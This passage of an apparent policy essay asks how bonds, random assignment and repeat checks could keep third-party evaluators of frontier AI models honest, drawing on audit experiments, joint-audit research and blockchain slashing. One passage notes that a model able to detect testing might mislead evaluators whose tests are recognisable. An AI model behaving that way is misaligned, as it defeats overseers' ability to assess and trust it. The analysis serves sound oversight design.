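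Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with that regulator on a two-year experiment, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements they reported.

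The experiment covered all 473 plants that were subject to these audits in two industrial regions, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly put 233 plants in the treatment group and left 240 under the old system. The treatment changed four things:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
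- Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these repeat readings. The least accurate quarter of auditors earned 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of control plants, which showed how accurate the ordinary audits were. Auditors had reported that 93% of control plants were within the legal limit for airborne particles, including 73% with readings between 75% and 100% of the limit. In the repeat readings, only 19% were in that range and 59% were over the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of the audit readings falsely showed compliance.

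The treatment cut false compliance readings by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked in both groups at once, and the same firm reported differently depending on who had hired it. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm only with itself, its readings at treatment plants were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance, so the drop was not simply due to better auditors moving to the treatment group. Trying to pick out honest evaluators may therefore be the wrong approach for a regulator, since the same auditor could be honest under one arrangement and lenient under another in the same month.

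About six months after the last audits, treatment plants also polluted less than control plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Part of the average difference comes from a few control plants with extremely high readings. Capping the highest 1% of readings reduces the difference to 0.11 standard deviations, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think the extreme readings were real.

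It is hard to say which of the four changes produced the results, because every plant in the treatment group received all four and the sample was too small to test them separately. The changes also depend on each other. Without repeat readings, an auditor could keep the higher fee or return some of it to the plant. Repeat readings alone would do little if plants could still choose their auditor, because a reputation for leniency would still attract clients. Random assignment would not help much if the fee did not cover the cost of measuring.

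In the second year, when accuracy began to affect pay, the pollution that auditors reported at treatment plants rose by about 0.26 standard deviations, while reports from control plants stayed flat. This is weaker evidence than the main result, since the new pay began at all treatment plants at the same time and something else might have changed with it. But it is the part of the experiment most like a bond. An auditor in the least accurate quarter earned 17,500 rupees (about $350) less per audit than one in the most accurate half, and that difference seems to have been enough to change what auditors reported.

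The $350 was enough because somebody was repeating the auditors' measurements. Losing a licence would have cost an auditor far more, yet that threat had achieved little in the years when nobody checked. A bond on a frontier evaluator, however large, could fail in the same way if nobody checks the evaluator's work.

### What the developer lets the evaluator see

Gujarat's auditors could take readings at the chimney themselves, but an evaluator of a frontier model depends on the developer for access to the model and often for the computers to test it on. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, studied the effects of this kind of dependence using documents from twelve African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by government AI safety institutes. In the African projects, evaluators who designed their own tests but did not control the computing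 power, funding or model access had partial independence at most. In a 2025 joint exercise, Kenyan researchers built new tests for fraud and phishing, but there is no record that they ran any models. Singapore and the United Kingdom led that work.

The sample is small and most of the projects had little to do with frontier safety, but the mechanism probably carries over. Adan and colleagues use Meredith Whittaker's idea of structural capture, in which researchers who rely on the industry's infrastructure feel pressure to avoid findings that might lose them access later, even if nobody censors them. Kalkar and colleagues add that developers have reportedly given evaluators very little time, which makes a shallow test more likely even if the evaluator isn't afraid of losing access.

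A bond gives an evaluator a financial reason to insist on better access before it approves anything. But an evaluator that can work only inside two or three companies may fear being shut out more than losing its deposit. It could also lose the deposit over a flaw it had no chance of finding, if the developer hid the decisive evidence.

Narrow scope is the route to leniency that a bond would make worse. Suppose a developer asks an evaluator to assess one version of a model, without internet access, and only for biological weapons risk. The evaluator may correctly approve it even though the same model is dangerous with internet access. Kalkar and colleagues sensibly want every finding to state exactly what it covers and leaves out, but customers may still read the certificate as approval of the model in general. An evaluator with a deposit at stake would prefer the narrowest possible claim,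 since a narrower claim is less likely to prove false. Someone other than the developer and the evaluator would therefore have to write the claim.

Redaction comes after the evaluator has reached its verdict. It may not change the verdict, but it can remove the evidence outsiders would need to show that the verdict was wrong. For example, Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that too much developer control over an evaluator's access, notes or records could undermine the independence of an assessment, or at least its credibility. Such control would also weaken a bond, because an evaluator that expects the evidence to stay secret has little reason to fear forfeiture. A tribunal with the right to see the unredacted report could avoid this problem.

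### The AI Evaluator Forum's standard

Evaluators have tried to limit these pressures themselves. According to its *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organisations that published the AEF-1 standard on 4 December 2025. As Adan and colleagues summarise it, AEF-1 requires that evaluators can at least put open-ended queries to the model, and ideally examine its internal workings. They must also have enough computing power and time, and control the scope, the methods and the presentation of results. The developer may not control the evaluator's organisation or finances, and the evaluator must disclose conflicts of interest. *Frontier AI Auditing* also cites AEF-1 for the rule that payment should not depend on the result.

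On 18 September 2026, as developers were promising to let evaluators inside, the AI Evaluator Forum followed up with an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which sets five conditions. The letter had more than 100 signatories at first and later more than 200, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

1. Evaluators must be independent. No frontier developer may own or govern them, do other significant business with them or offer any reward that depends on their findings.
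2. Developers should embed several organisations with different expertise and let them publish their disagreements.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, access and terms, and should have a direct line to the company's board. Developers may redact findings only for a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
4. Developers must not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators need funding that will survive such conclusions.
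5. Evaluators should have the same access as the developer's own highly privileged staff.

The fourth condition directly addresses repeat business, although the letter does not say where the secure funding would come from. The third still gives developers wide discretion over redactions. Anthropic redacted METR's evidence because the evidence could help competitors, and a developer could probably defend most such redactions as protecting intellectual property, at least for a time. The letter proposes no deposit and no penalty for a wrong verdict.

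### Jobs, shares and donors

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman thinks the Forum's members are less independent than they appear. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes how billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that fund many of the evaluators, and how staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. For example, one member of METR's board used to be its chief operating officer and was a founding adviser to Transluce. Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and a charity tied to them paid for the environmental inspectors.

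None of this shows that a funder has ever made a verdict more lenient, and Bak-Coleman does not claim that it does. Bak-Coleman's argument is about whether outsiders can reasonably trust the arrangement. It uses METR's own test, which is whether a reasonable person who knew the full details would have materially less trust in the assessment.

After people involved with the Forum pointed Bak-Coleman to AEF-1, a second post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), examined its conflict-of-interest rules. The most telling criticism is that AEF-1's checklist covers only people who work for the developer or a direct competitor during the evaluation. It therefore misses people who have just left the developer, have recently finished consulting for it or are waiting for an offer. By comparison, the scientific journal *PNAS* asks its authors about the previous 48 months.

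Bak-Coleman's clearest example comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. One evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but the checklist recorded "No" for simultaneous employment, which was accurate but left out the talks. Bak-Coleman cites the disclosures in METR's own report, so METR seems to have told readers about the talks even though the checklist did not require it.

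A bond would only indirectly discourage employees from going easy on a developer that might hire them. The organisation posts the deposit, but the employee gets the job and may have left long before anyone discovers that a certificate was false. An organisation with a deposit at risk would have a reason to watch its staff more closely and might remove anyone discussing a job with the developer from the project, but a rule requiring their removal would be cheaper than a bond.

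Shares create a similar problem, because an evaluator's employee who owns part of the developer gains from a favourable verdict, while the employer loses the deposit if it is forfeited. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that lead auditors hold no direct equity in the company they audit and that everyone else on the team disclose any they hold.

Bak-Coleman also points out that AEF-1 bars control by the developer under evaluation but does not expressly bar control by one of its competitors. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's assessors. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not forbid the work. It is unclear from the public announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. A stake held by a competitor would push an evaluator towards harshness, and a bond that punishes only false approvals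 would not counter that pressure.

Donors are the hardest case. A donor that paid for a nonprofit's deposit and also held shares in the developer might lose $10 million on the bond and still profit overall, because the approved model had raised the value of its shares. Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 lets donors hold such stakes without disclosing them. Requiring disclosure would be easy, but it would be much harder to find enough money for this work from people with no connection to the AI industry.

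The Forum does not appear to have published a reply to the second post, which came out only on 3 December. In its letter, the Forum concedes that its list of conditions is incomplete and says that far more work is needed. The letter's ban on rewards that depend on findings would also cover a job offered in return for a good verdict, but not an unconditional job offer. An evaluator who hopes for an unconditional offer may still be lenient.

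### Two auditors, one opinion

A second evaluator might catch what a lenient first one lets through. Financial auditing has a version of this called the joint audit, in which two firms share the work and sign a single report. France has required joint audits for many companies since 1966, partly because lawmakers thought managers would find it harder to collude with two auditors than with one. Denmark had a similar requirement for listed companies until 2005.

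Deng, Lu and colleagues (2014), in *Do Joint Audits Improve or Impair Audit Quality?*, built a model that compares joint audits with audits by a single firm. They measured quality by the precision of the evidence, meaning how closely it reflects the company's true finances. In the model, when one large and one small firm audit together, each has a reason to leave work to the other, and their combined evidence can be less precise than a single firm's.

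Varian's free-riding formula gives a rough idea of how this can happen. Suppose a large firm working alone would keep looking until the chance of missing a serious error had fallen to 5%. In a joint audit it bears only 60% of the loss from a missed error, so extra work is worth less to it and it stops at 5% ÷ 0.6, or about 8.3%. The small firm bears the other 40% and finds evidence more expensive to gather. It would have stopped even earlier by itself, so it adds nothing. Adding the second firm therefore raises the chance of an undetected error from 5% to about 8.3%. Two AI evaluators that split a single bond would have the same weakened incentive.

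In practice, joint audits seem to make little difference to audit quality. Dijkgraaf, Hoogstins and Maasland (2021), in *Effects of and experiences with joint audit*, reviewed the research for the Dutch finance ministry and found that the vast majority of studies detected no effect. Most of these studies look at abnormal accruals, the part of a company's reported profit that comes from accounting adjustments not explained by its ordinary business. Large ones can be a sign that managers have manipulated the accounts.

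Denmark is the most useful comparison because the same companies operated under both regimes. Lesage and colleagues (2017) followed listed non-financial Danish companies from 2002 to 2010, before and after the law changed, and found no association between joint audits and abnormal accruals. Holm and Thinggaard (2018) studied the period just after the change and found no difference in accruals between companies with one large auditor and companies that had kept two auditors. Most of the Danish finance chiefs they surveyed did not think audit quality differed.

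André and colleagues (2016) compared French companies with Italian and British ones and again found no significant difference. Most studies find that companies pay more for a joint audit, although a few find no increase.

The French audit regulator disagrees with this verdict. It told Dijkgraaf and colleagues that a second auditor makes collusion less likely and helps both firms stand up to management, and it noted that France has had comparatively few big accounting scandals. The regulator had not tested these claims, but they are not easy to dismiss, because a study of average accruals could easily miss an effect on rare, serious fraud. Such an effect would be relevant here because a safety certificate is also meant to guard against rare, serious failures.

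Some evidence does point towards free-riding. Hoos and colleagues (2019) asked senior auditors in the Netherlands to judge whether a company could stay in business. Those in a joint audit were the least sceptical of all, and significantly less sceptical than those who expected a colleague in their own firm to review their work. Sharing the blame may have made the joint auditors relax. Haak and colleagues (2018) found that audit quality was lower when the two firms divided the work more evenly. French rules encourage an even division, treating a split of up to 60–40 as balanced.

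That division limits what we can learn from joint audits about a panel of AI evaluators. French auditors each assess the overall risks and review some of each other's work, but they split the detailed procedures to avoid doing them twice, so most of the accounts get a close look from only one firm. The arrangement is less like a panel where several evaluators test for the same danger and any of them can refuse certification than like one where each tests for a different danger. Two evaluators that each did the whole job and reported separately might do better than joint auditors have, but they would cost more.

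### When evaluators miss the same flaw

Evaluators may make the same mistake even when they work separately and do their best. Dijkgraaf and colleagues describe a study by Marmousez (2019) in which audit quality was lower when both joint auditors came from the four largest firms than when only one did. Marmousez attributes this to the big firms' similar methods, which lead them to rely on each other's work and try less hard. Other studies find that two large firms do best, so the evidence is mixed.

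Shared methods weaken the protection that multiple evaluators provide. Suppose each of three evaluators has a 10% chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss it only 0.1% of the time. Now suppose half of that 10% comes from a shared blind spot, perhaps a kind of flaw that no standard test can detect. Each evaluator still misses the flaw 10% of the time, but all three now miss it about 5% of the time, fifty times as often as before. Adding seven more evaluators with the same blind spot would leave the figure at about 5%.

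Frontier evaluators may share several blind spots. A model that can detect when it is being tested may mislead every evaluator whose tests are recognisable. Evaluators inside the same company may rely on the same logs, so they would all miss an event that the developer never recorded. Staff who move between a small number of organisations take their methods with them. A common standard such as AEF-1 could add to the problem if it prescribed particular tests, although it currently leaves the choice of methods to the evaluator.

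If the evaluators share a blind spot, a developer whose model has a flaw there does not need to bribe anyone, even when all of them must approve.

A bond cannot make evaluators find a flaw that no known test reveals, and it could make their testing more alike. If a tribunal excused any evaluator that had followed accepted practice, the safest way to protect a deposit would be to run the same tests as everyone else. An evaluator that tried an unusual method and missed a flaw would find it harder to defend itself.

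The Forum's call for developers to embed organisations with different expertise, and to let them publish their disagreements, is more relevant here. A regulator could also measure the overlap directly by planting flaws in models and checking which flaws all the evaluators miss. Duflo and colleagues mention a similar theoretical scheme, proposed by Rahman in 2012, in which an inspector's employer secretly changes something at random and checks whether the inspector reports it.

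## How large one evaluator's bond would have to be

In Gujarat, a difference of about $350 per audit was enough to change what auditors reported. A frontier developer can offer an evaluator far more than a textile plant can offer its auditor, so a bond for frontier AI would have to be much larger. Its size would depend on the bribe it has to outweigh and on the chance that a corrupt evaluator loses it.

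### Becker and Stigler's bond

The idea of a bond against bribery is more than fifty years old. Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, proposed that police officers, inspectors and other enforcers post a bond and lose it for malfeasance. Olken (2017), in *Corruption Lecture*, writes out the model behind the proposal. An inspector earns a wage w and could earn a lower wage v elsewhere. If he takes a bribe b, there is a chance p that someone finds out, and he then loses both the job and the bribe and falls back on v. Otherwise he keeps the bribe and the wage. Honesty pays exactly as well as bribery when

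w = pv + (1 − p)(b + w)

which rearranges to

w − v = b(1 − p)/p

To deter a $10,000 bribe when the chance of discovery is one in five, the job has to pay $40,000 more than the alternative. Paying every inspector that much extra would be expensive, so Becker and Stigler suggested charging inspectors $40,000 for the job. Inspectors then earn no more overall than they could elsewhere, but each still has $40,000 to lose if caught.

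Checking on inspectors costs money, whereas a larger bond apparently costs society nothing, so it seems the state could check very rarely and demand an enormous bond. Olken objects that a state holding large entry fees would be tempted to fire inspectors without cause. Giving forfeited bonds to the state prevents rival evaluators from receiving them, but it creates this temptation.

### When an evaluator refuses

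The same reasoning gives a condition for evaluators. Let S be the evaluator's bond, V the future income it would lose if someone exposed it, and p the chance that a false approval leads to forfeiture. An evaluator that refuses a bribe b keeps S + V. One that accepts, and can keep the bribe whatever happens later, expects to end up with b + (1 − p)(S + V). It does better by refusing when

p(S + V) > b

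The left-hand side is the evaluator's acceptance price. If a certificate depends on this evaluator alone, that price has to exceed the developer's profit from corruption, G, which is the most the developer would pay. The bond therefore has to be larger than G/p − V.

If p is 0.5 and no future income is at stake, bonds of $10 million, $50 million and $100 million produce acceptance prices of $5 million, $25 million and $50 million, the prices of evaluators A, B and C respectively in the earlier examples. Raising A's price to $35 million would require a bond of $70 million.

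This condition is stricter than Becker and Stigler's because the evaluator keeps the bribe even if it loses the bond. In *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle*, Dickens, Katz and colleagues (1989) likewise found that a dishonest employee's bond has to be at least the gain from cheating divided by the chance of detection. Confiscating the bribe would halve the necessary bond if p were 0.5, but would reduce it by only a tenth if p were 0.1. Confiscation would also be difficult if the evaluator had already enjoyed the bribe, such as a job or a year's access to a model.

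The value of p is easy to overestimate because an investigation may fail to prove anything. In an experiment published in 2007 and described in the same lecture, Olken raised the chance that the government would audit an Indonesian village's road project from 4% to 100%. The share of reported spending that was missing fell only from about 28% to about 19%. Auditors found problems in 90% of the villages, but most were poor paperwork or skipped procedures, which did not prove that anyone had stolen money. An evaluator could similarly expect every model it approved to be checked again and still think it unlikely that it would lose its bond.

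V can be overestimated too. As in Olken's formula, it includes only what the evaluator earns beyond its next best option. If the staff could all move to equally well-paid jobs, V is close to zero in money terms, however large the organisation's budget. V can also include future bribes, since an evaluator that expects to sell many verdicts has a reason to avoid being caught selling the first.

Future income also deters bribery only if somebody is checking. Olken discusses a study by Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2003) of the prices that hospitals in Buenos Aires paid for identical supplies during a crackdown on corruption. Prices fell by about 15% in the first nine months, when monitoring was most intense, and were still about 10% below their old level after it eased. The fall was significantly larger where purchasing officers were better paid, but only in the second period. This fits the formula,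 because a good salary adds nothing to the acceptance price when p is zero, and when p is very high most officials will behave honestly even without one.

### A 90-day delay at Anthropic

Anthropic's accounts, published as it prepared to sell shares to the public, allow a rough calculation for a frontier developer. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or about $16.6 billion per 90 days. Suppose an evaluator finds a dangerous flaw in a new model, and fixing it would cause a 90-day delay that cost the company a tenth of its revenue for that period. A false certificate would then be worth about $1.7 billion to the company. With p at 0.5 and V at zero, a lone evaluator would need a bond of about $3.3 billion. If the bond's funder wanted a return of 10% a year, the bond would cost about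 $330 million a year.

Only the revenue figure comes from the accounts, and the rest are assumptions chosen for illustration. The table varies the two that matter most.

| Share of 90 days' revenue lost | Value of a false certificate | Bond if p = 0.9 | Bond if p = 0.5 | Bond if p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.17 billion | $0.18 billion | $0.33 billion | $1.7 billion |
| 10% | $1.7 billion | $1.8 billion | $3.3 billion | $17 billion |
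| 30% | $5.0 billion | $5.5 billion | $10 billion | $50 billion |

At a 10% return, the annual cost ranges from $18 million in the cheapest case to $5 billion in the most expensive. Interest on the deposit would reduce this cost. If the deposit earned 4%, the net cost of the $3.3 billion bond would be about $200 million a year.

Lost revenue may overstate the developer's loss, because a company that sells less also spends less on computing. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which leaves out stock-based pay and some charitable charges, was 15%. If all its costs fell in line with its revenue, the delay would cost it only about $250 million in profit, and a bond of $500 million would be enough. Costs would probably fall much less than that, since the company has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. Anthropic's revenue also rose by 47% in one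 quarter, and another quarter like that would raise the bond from $3.3 billion to about $4.9 billion. A refusal to certify the model shortly before a share sale could cost the company far more than the lost sales would.

The required bond also depends on the legal penalty for failing an evaluation. Kofman and Lawarree (1993), in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, modelled an auditor who can collude with the manager being audited, and found that raising the manager's punishment raises the bribe the manager may offer. If failing an evaluation meant a $1 billion fine as well as the delay, a false certificate would be worth about $2.7 billion to the developer, and the bond would have to grow to about $5.3 billion. Legislators who make certificates more important would therefore have to require larger bonds.

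A bond that is too small may not change the verdict. In *Corruption and optimal law enforcement* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2001), an offender and an enforcer agree on a bribe whenever it would leave both better off, and they divide the gain according to their bargaining power. In the $1.7 billion example, an evaluator with no bond and equal bargaining power would receive about $830 million. A $100 million bond would raise the bribe to about $860 million, and the developer would still get its certificate. The bond would prevent bribery only where a false certificate was worth less than $50 million. Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge that real deals can fall through when one side misjudges what the other will accept, so an inadequate bond might also stop some larger bribes.

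### More than evaluators own

Published figures for evaluators and similar organisations are far below these amounts. METR's tax filing for 2024, the latest in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, shows spending of $8.2 million and net assets of $5.4 million. The yearly cost of a $3.3 billion bond would have been about forty times that spending. If METR had deposited all its net assets, its acceptance price at even odds of forfeiture would have been $2.7 million. Anthropic took in that much about every twenty minutes in the third quarter of 2026. METR may have grown much larger since 2024, but it would have to be hundreds of times larger to change the conclusion.

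The funding of two research organisations that do not certify models gives a sense of what donors will pay for work in this field. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a $22.7 million grant for general support in October 2026. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reports that AVERI, a think tank on AI auditing, had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it sought to pay for 14 staff and two years of operations. A bond as large as Epoch AI's grant would deter bribes of up to about $11 million, less than 1% of the certificate's value in the example.

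A large firm could raise more. But a $3.3 billion bond would back only one certificate, and it is more than three times the minimum that Accenture expects to invest in embedded evaluation over five years.

Fining a corrupt evaluator afterwards would avoid tying up money in advance, but the evaluator still could not pay more than it owned. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows how this weakens deterrence. Someone with $30,000 in assets treats an accident that creates a $100,000 liability exactly like one that creates a $30,000 liability, because he will lose $30,000 either way. Shavell also gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. A court could order METR to pay $3.3 billion, but the threat would deter it no more than a fine equal to everything it owned.

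A bond guarantees that the money is there, but small evaluators that cannot raise the deposit cannot do the work.

A larger bond may also reduce the chance that anyone enforces it. Dickens and colleagues asked why employers spend so much on monitoring staff when, in theory, they could demand huge bonds and hardly monitor at all. Lack of cash did not fully explain this, since most workers could afford to deposit something and employers rarely ask even for that. They thought the main reason was probably that people are reluctant to impose punishments that seem out of proportion to the offence. Courts have also long refused to enforce contracts that set a penalty above the actual loss.

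A false safety certificate could do enough harm to justify a very large penalty, and a legislature could write the forfeiture into law rather than leave it to contracts. But a tribunal might hesitate to take $3.3 billion from an evaluator whose mistake had not yet hurt anyone. If doubling the bond halved the chance of forfeiture, the evaluator's acceptance price would not change.

### Flaws that surface late

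p depends partly on how long the bond stays on deposit. Suppose that each year there is a 20% chance that investigators discover a false certificate and the evaluator forfeits its bond. The chance of forfeiture is then 20% within one year, 49% within three and 67% within five, so the bond has to stay on deposit for about three years to reach the even odds assumed above. At 10% a year, it would cost about $1 billion for one certificate. Returning the bond after one year would save some of that cost, but the bond would have to be $8.3 billion because p would be only 0.2.

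A steady 20% a year is probably optimistic. Developers often replace their leading models within months, and once customers have moved on, few people have reason to keep looking for flaws in the old one. An evaluator that expects this will worry mostly about the first year.

Frequent releases increase the total amount of bond required. If a developer releases three models a year and each certificate needs its own bond for three years, nine bonds are outstanding at once, worth about $30 billion in total. Using one bond for all nine certificates would be much cheaper, but it would weaken the deterrent after the first offence. With one false certificate, the evaluator has a 50% chance of losing its bond. With two, if investigators are equally likely to discover each, the chance is 75%. The second false certificate therefore adds only half as much risk as the first, and the evaluator would sell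 it for about $830 million instead of $1.7 billion. Dickens and colleagues mention the classic version of this problem, in which a thief who faces execution for stealing $10 might as well steal $10,000.

### What a large bond does to honest evaluators

If the rules punish every false certificate, an honest evaluator can also lose its bond by missing a flaw. Suppose 2% of the models it approves in good faith do not meet the standard, and half of those failures are discovered. With a $3.3 billion bond, its expected loss is $33 million per certificate, four times what METR spent in 2024. It would have to charge at least that much on top of its ordinary costs and the cost of the capital, or turn down the work.

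If it does take the work, it may refuse to approve sound models. Let q be the evaluator's own estimate of the chance that a model fails the standard. Approving the model exposes the evaluator to an expected loss of q × p × S. Suppose a successful approval is worth $1 million to it in reputation and future work, and p is 0.5. The evaluator will then refuse whenever q is above the following level:

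| Bond | Highest chance of a flaw at which the evaluator still approves |
|---|---|
| $10 million | 20% |
| $100 million | 2% |
| $3.3 billion | 0.06% |

No test available today could make an evaluator 99.94% sure that a frontier model was safe, so an evaluator with the largest bond would refuse to certify almost every model. It might well be right to demand such confidence about a catastrophic risk, but a regulator should choose that threshold for safety reasons, and here the price of bribery determines it instead.

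Routine refusals would also give developers less reason to make their models safe. Polinsky and Shavell found a similar effect when enforcers are rewarded for reporting violations. The rewards protect against bribery but encourage enforcers to frame innocent people. If offenders expect to pay $1,000 and innocent people $200, obeying the law saves only $800. In the Anthropic example, suppose evaluators refuse every unsafe model but also 60% of the safe ones. Making a model safe then raises its chance of approval only from zero to 40%, so the developer expects to save about $670 million, compared with $1.7 billion if evaluators approved every safe model.

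Much of this problem disappears if an evaluator loses its bond only when it was corrupt or careless. Shavell (1986) found that a fault-based rule gives people with few assets a stronger reason to take care. Suppose an evaluator has posted $10 million, and $1 million of extra testing would reduce its chance of issuing a false certificate from 15% to 10%. Assume that every false certificate comes to light. If the evaluator loses the bond for every false certificate, the extra tests save it an expected $500,000, so it skips them. If careful evaluators never lose the bond, the tests remove its entire 15% chance of losing the $10 million and save it an expected $1.5 million, so it runs them. A fairly small bond can therefore make an evaluator careful, provided that someone can tell whether it was, but would still be far too small to outweigh a billion-dollar bribe.

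A required deposit keeps out evaluators that cannot afford it. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) examines how much wealth the state should require of people before letting them engage in a risky activity. A requirement keeps out people who would be careless because they have little to lose, but it also keeps out some whose activity would do more good than harm. Shavell showed that the best requirement is always lower than the full harm a person might cause. People whose assets fall just short of that harm are almost as careful as those who could pay for all of it, so admitting them does very little damage and allows some worthwhile activity.

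This argument only partly supports a lower bond for evaluators. In Shavell's analysis, parties gradually take less care as their assets shrink. With bribery, a bond that is slightly too small may fail completely if the developer knows how large a bribe the evaluator would accept. But a regulator would not know in advance exactly what each certificate was worth, and a moderate bond would still protect the less valuable ones.

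Shutting out small evaluators could do serious harm, because few organisations have the skills to examine frontier models. A multibillion-dollar deposit would leave the work to very large companies, which are more likely to do other business with the developers. The remaining evaluators could also become too important to punish, as Comodo may have been among certificate authorities.

### Who would put up the money

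A nonprofit evaluator would most obviously turn to donors to fund its bond, but it cannot accept money from everyone if it wants to stay independent. METR's *Why donate?* rules out donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. AVERI, which does not certify anyone, has accepted donations from current and former non-executive employees of such companies, according to Fortune. A donor might also lend the deposit, in which case forfeiture would cost the donor its money and the evaluator would mainly lose the donor's goodwill. That loss could still matter a great deal to a nonprofit with few supporters, and the donor would have a reason to monitor the evaluator because its own money was at risk.

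A government could lend the deposit instead, but forfeiture would then only move public money from one account to another. Investors are a third possibility. Apollo Research (2026) announced in January that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Such a company could sell shares to pay for a bond, but its shareholders would want a return, which would most likely come from developers' fees.

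A developer could easily afford the money. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, so a $3.3 billion deposit would take up about 2% of it. The effect would depend on who got the money back:

- If the evaluator kept the deposit after a successful approval but had to return it after a refusal, the bond would become an enormous reward for approving. Even with a 50% chance of losing it later, an evaluator that approved an unsafe model would expect to gain about $1.7 billion.
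- If the evaluator kept the deposit whatever its verdict and lost it only for a false approval, it would have the full amount at risk. But the developer would be giving away $3.3 billion for each evaluation, and the hope of being chosen again could influence the evaluator more than the bond did.
- If the deposit went back to the developer unless the certificate proved false, the evaluator would have nothing at stake except its future income. The developer would bear the loss.

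The third version can still deter bribery, because it makes a false certificate less valuable to the developer. Let F be the amount the developer would lose if investigators exposed the false certificate. After paying a bribe b, the developer also expects to lose pF, so it will offer at most G − pF. The evaluator still wants at least p(S + V), so no bribe can satisfy both of them if

p(S + V + F) > G

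A dollar deposited by the developer therefore deters bribery as much as a dollar deposited by the evaluator, as long as both would forfeit their deposits after the same investigation. In the example, a developer deposit of $3.3 billion would be enough even if the evaluator had posted nothing. It would also discourage the developer from hiding a flaw that an honest evaluator might miss, which a bond on the evaluator cannot do. The evaluator would still need its own bond, because otherwise it would lose nothing by doing a careless job, but a bond as small as $10 million could make $1 million of extra testing worthwhile.

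## What changes when several bonds are forfeited together

Few evaluators could post a multibillion-dollar bond alone, but several could each post a smaller one for the same certificate. If they all forfeited their deposits when the certificate proved false, a developer might have to offer bribes worth more than the combined total. Proof-of-stake blockchains depend on a similar sum, and their designers have studied when it equals the price of an attack.

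### How blockchains price an attack

On a proof-of-stake blockchain, participants called validators deposit stakes and vote on which batch of transactions, or block, comes next. On Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, the stake is at least 32 ether, the blockchain's own currency. In the most common design, a block becomes final once validators with two thirds of the total stake have voted for it.

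An attacker profits by making two conflicting versions of the ledger final. In one, it pays an exchange in return for dollars, and in the other, the payment never happened. Each version needs votes from two thirds of the stake, so the two groups of voters must overlap by at least one third of the stake (2/3 + 2/3 − 1). The validators in the overlap have signed both versions, and their signatures prove it, so the software can slash their stake. The attack therefore costs at least a third of all the stake.

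*STAKESURE* (Deb, Raynor and Kannan, 2024) defines a blockchain as safe if the cost of corrupting it exceeds the profit from doing so. By the paper's figures, Ethereum held about $410 billion in assets and $33 billion in stake in June 2023, and an attack would have cost about $11 billion. Although that is far less than $410 billion, an attacker could not simply take the assets, because honest validators would reject an invalid transfer. The attacker could profit only by reversing payments for which someone had already handed over something outside the blockchain, such as dollars. An exchange can avoid this risk by waiting to pay out until honest users have agreed on which version of the ledger came first.

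A regulator could lower the value of a false safety certificate in a similar way. It could limit a newly certified developer to selling to a tenth of its customers for the first three months. If investigators exposed a false certificate in that time, it would have been worth roughly a tenth as much to the developer. This would do little about flaws that take years to surface.

### Bribery with and without slashing

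Some blockchains have relied on a softer deterrent instead of slashing. Validators hold their stake in the blockchain's own currency, which would lose value after a successful attack. *The cryptoeconomics of slashing*, an a16z crypto article by Sreeram Kannan and Soubhik Deb, shows why this deterrent fails against bribery even if an attack would make the currency worthless.

Suppose 300 validators have each staked $1 million and earn $50,000 for honest work. An attacker offers each of them $60,000 for joining an attack that fails, and $1 for joining one that succeeds. A validator would end up with the following amounts:

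| Without slashing | Attack fails | Attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses the bribe | $1,050,000 | $0 |
| Accepts the bribe | $1,060,000 | $1 |

Accepting pays better in both cases. If every validator works this out, the attack succeeds and the attacker spends $300 to destroy $300 million.

With slashing, a validator that refuses keeps its stake even if the attack succeeds, and one that accepts loses its stake either way:

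| With slashing | Attack fails | Attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses the bribe | $1,050,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Accepts the bribe | $60,000 | $1 |

The attacker now has to offer more than $1 million to each of the 100 validators it needs, so the attack costs at least $100 million. Both men worked at EigenLabs, whose product relies on slashing, but that doesn't affect the arithmetic.

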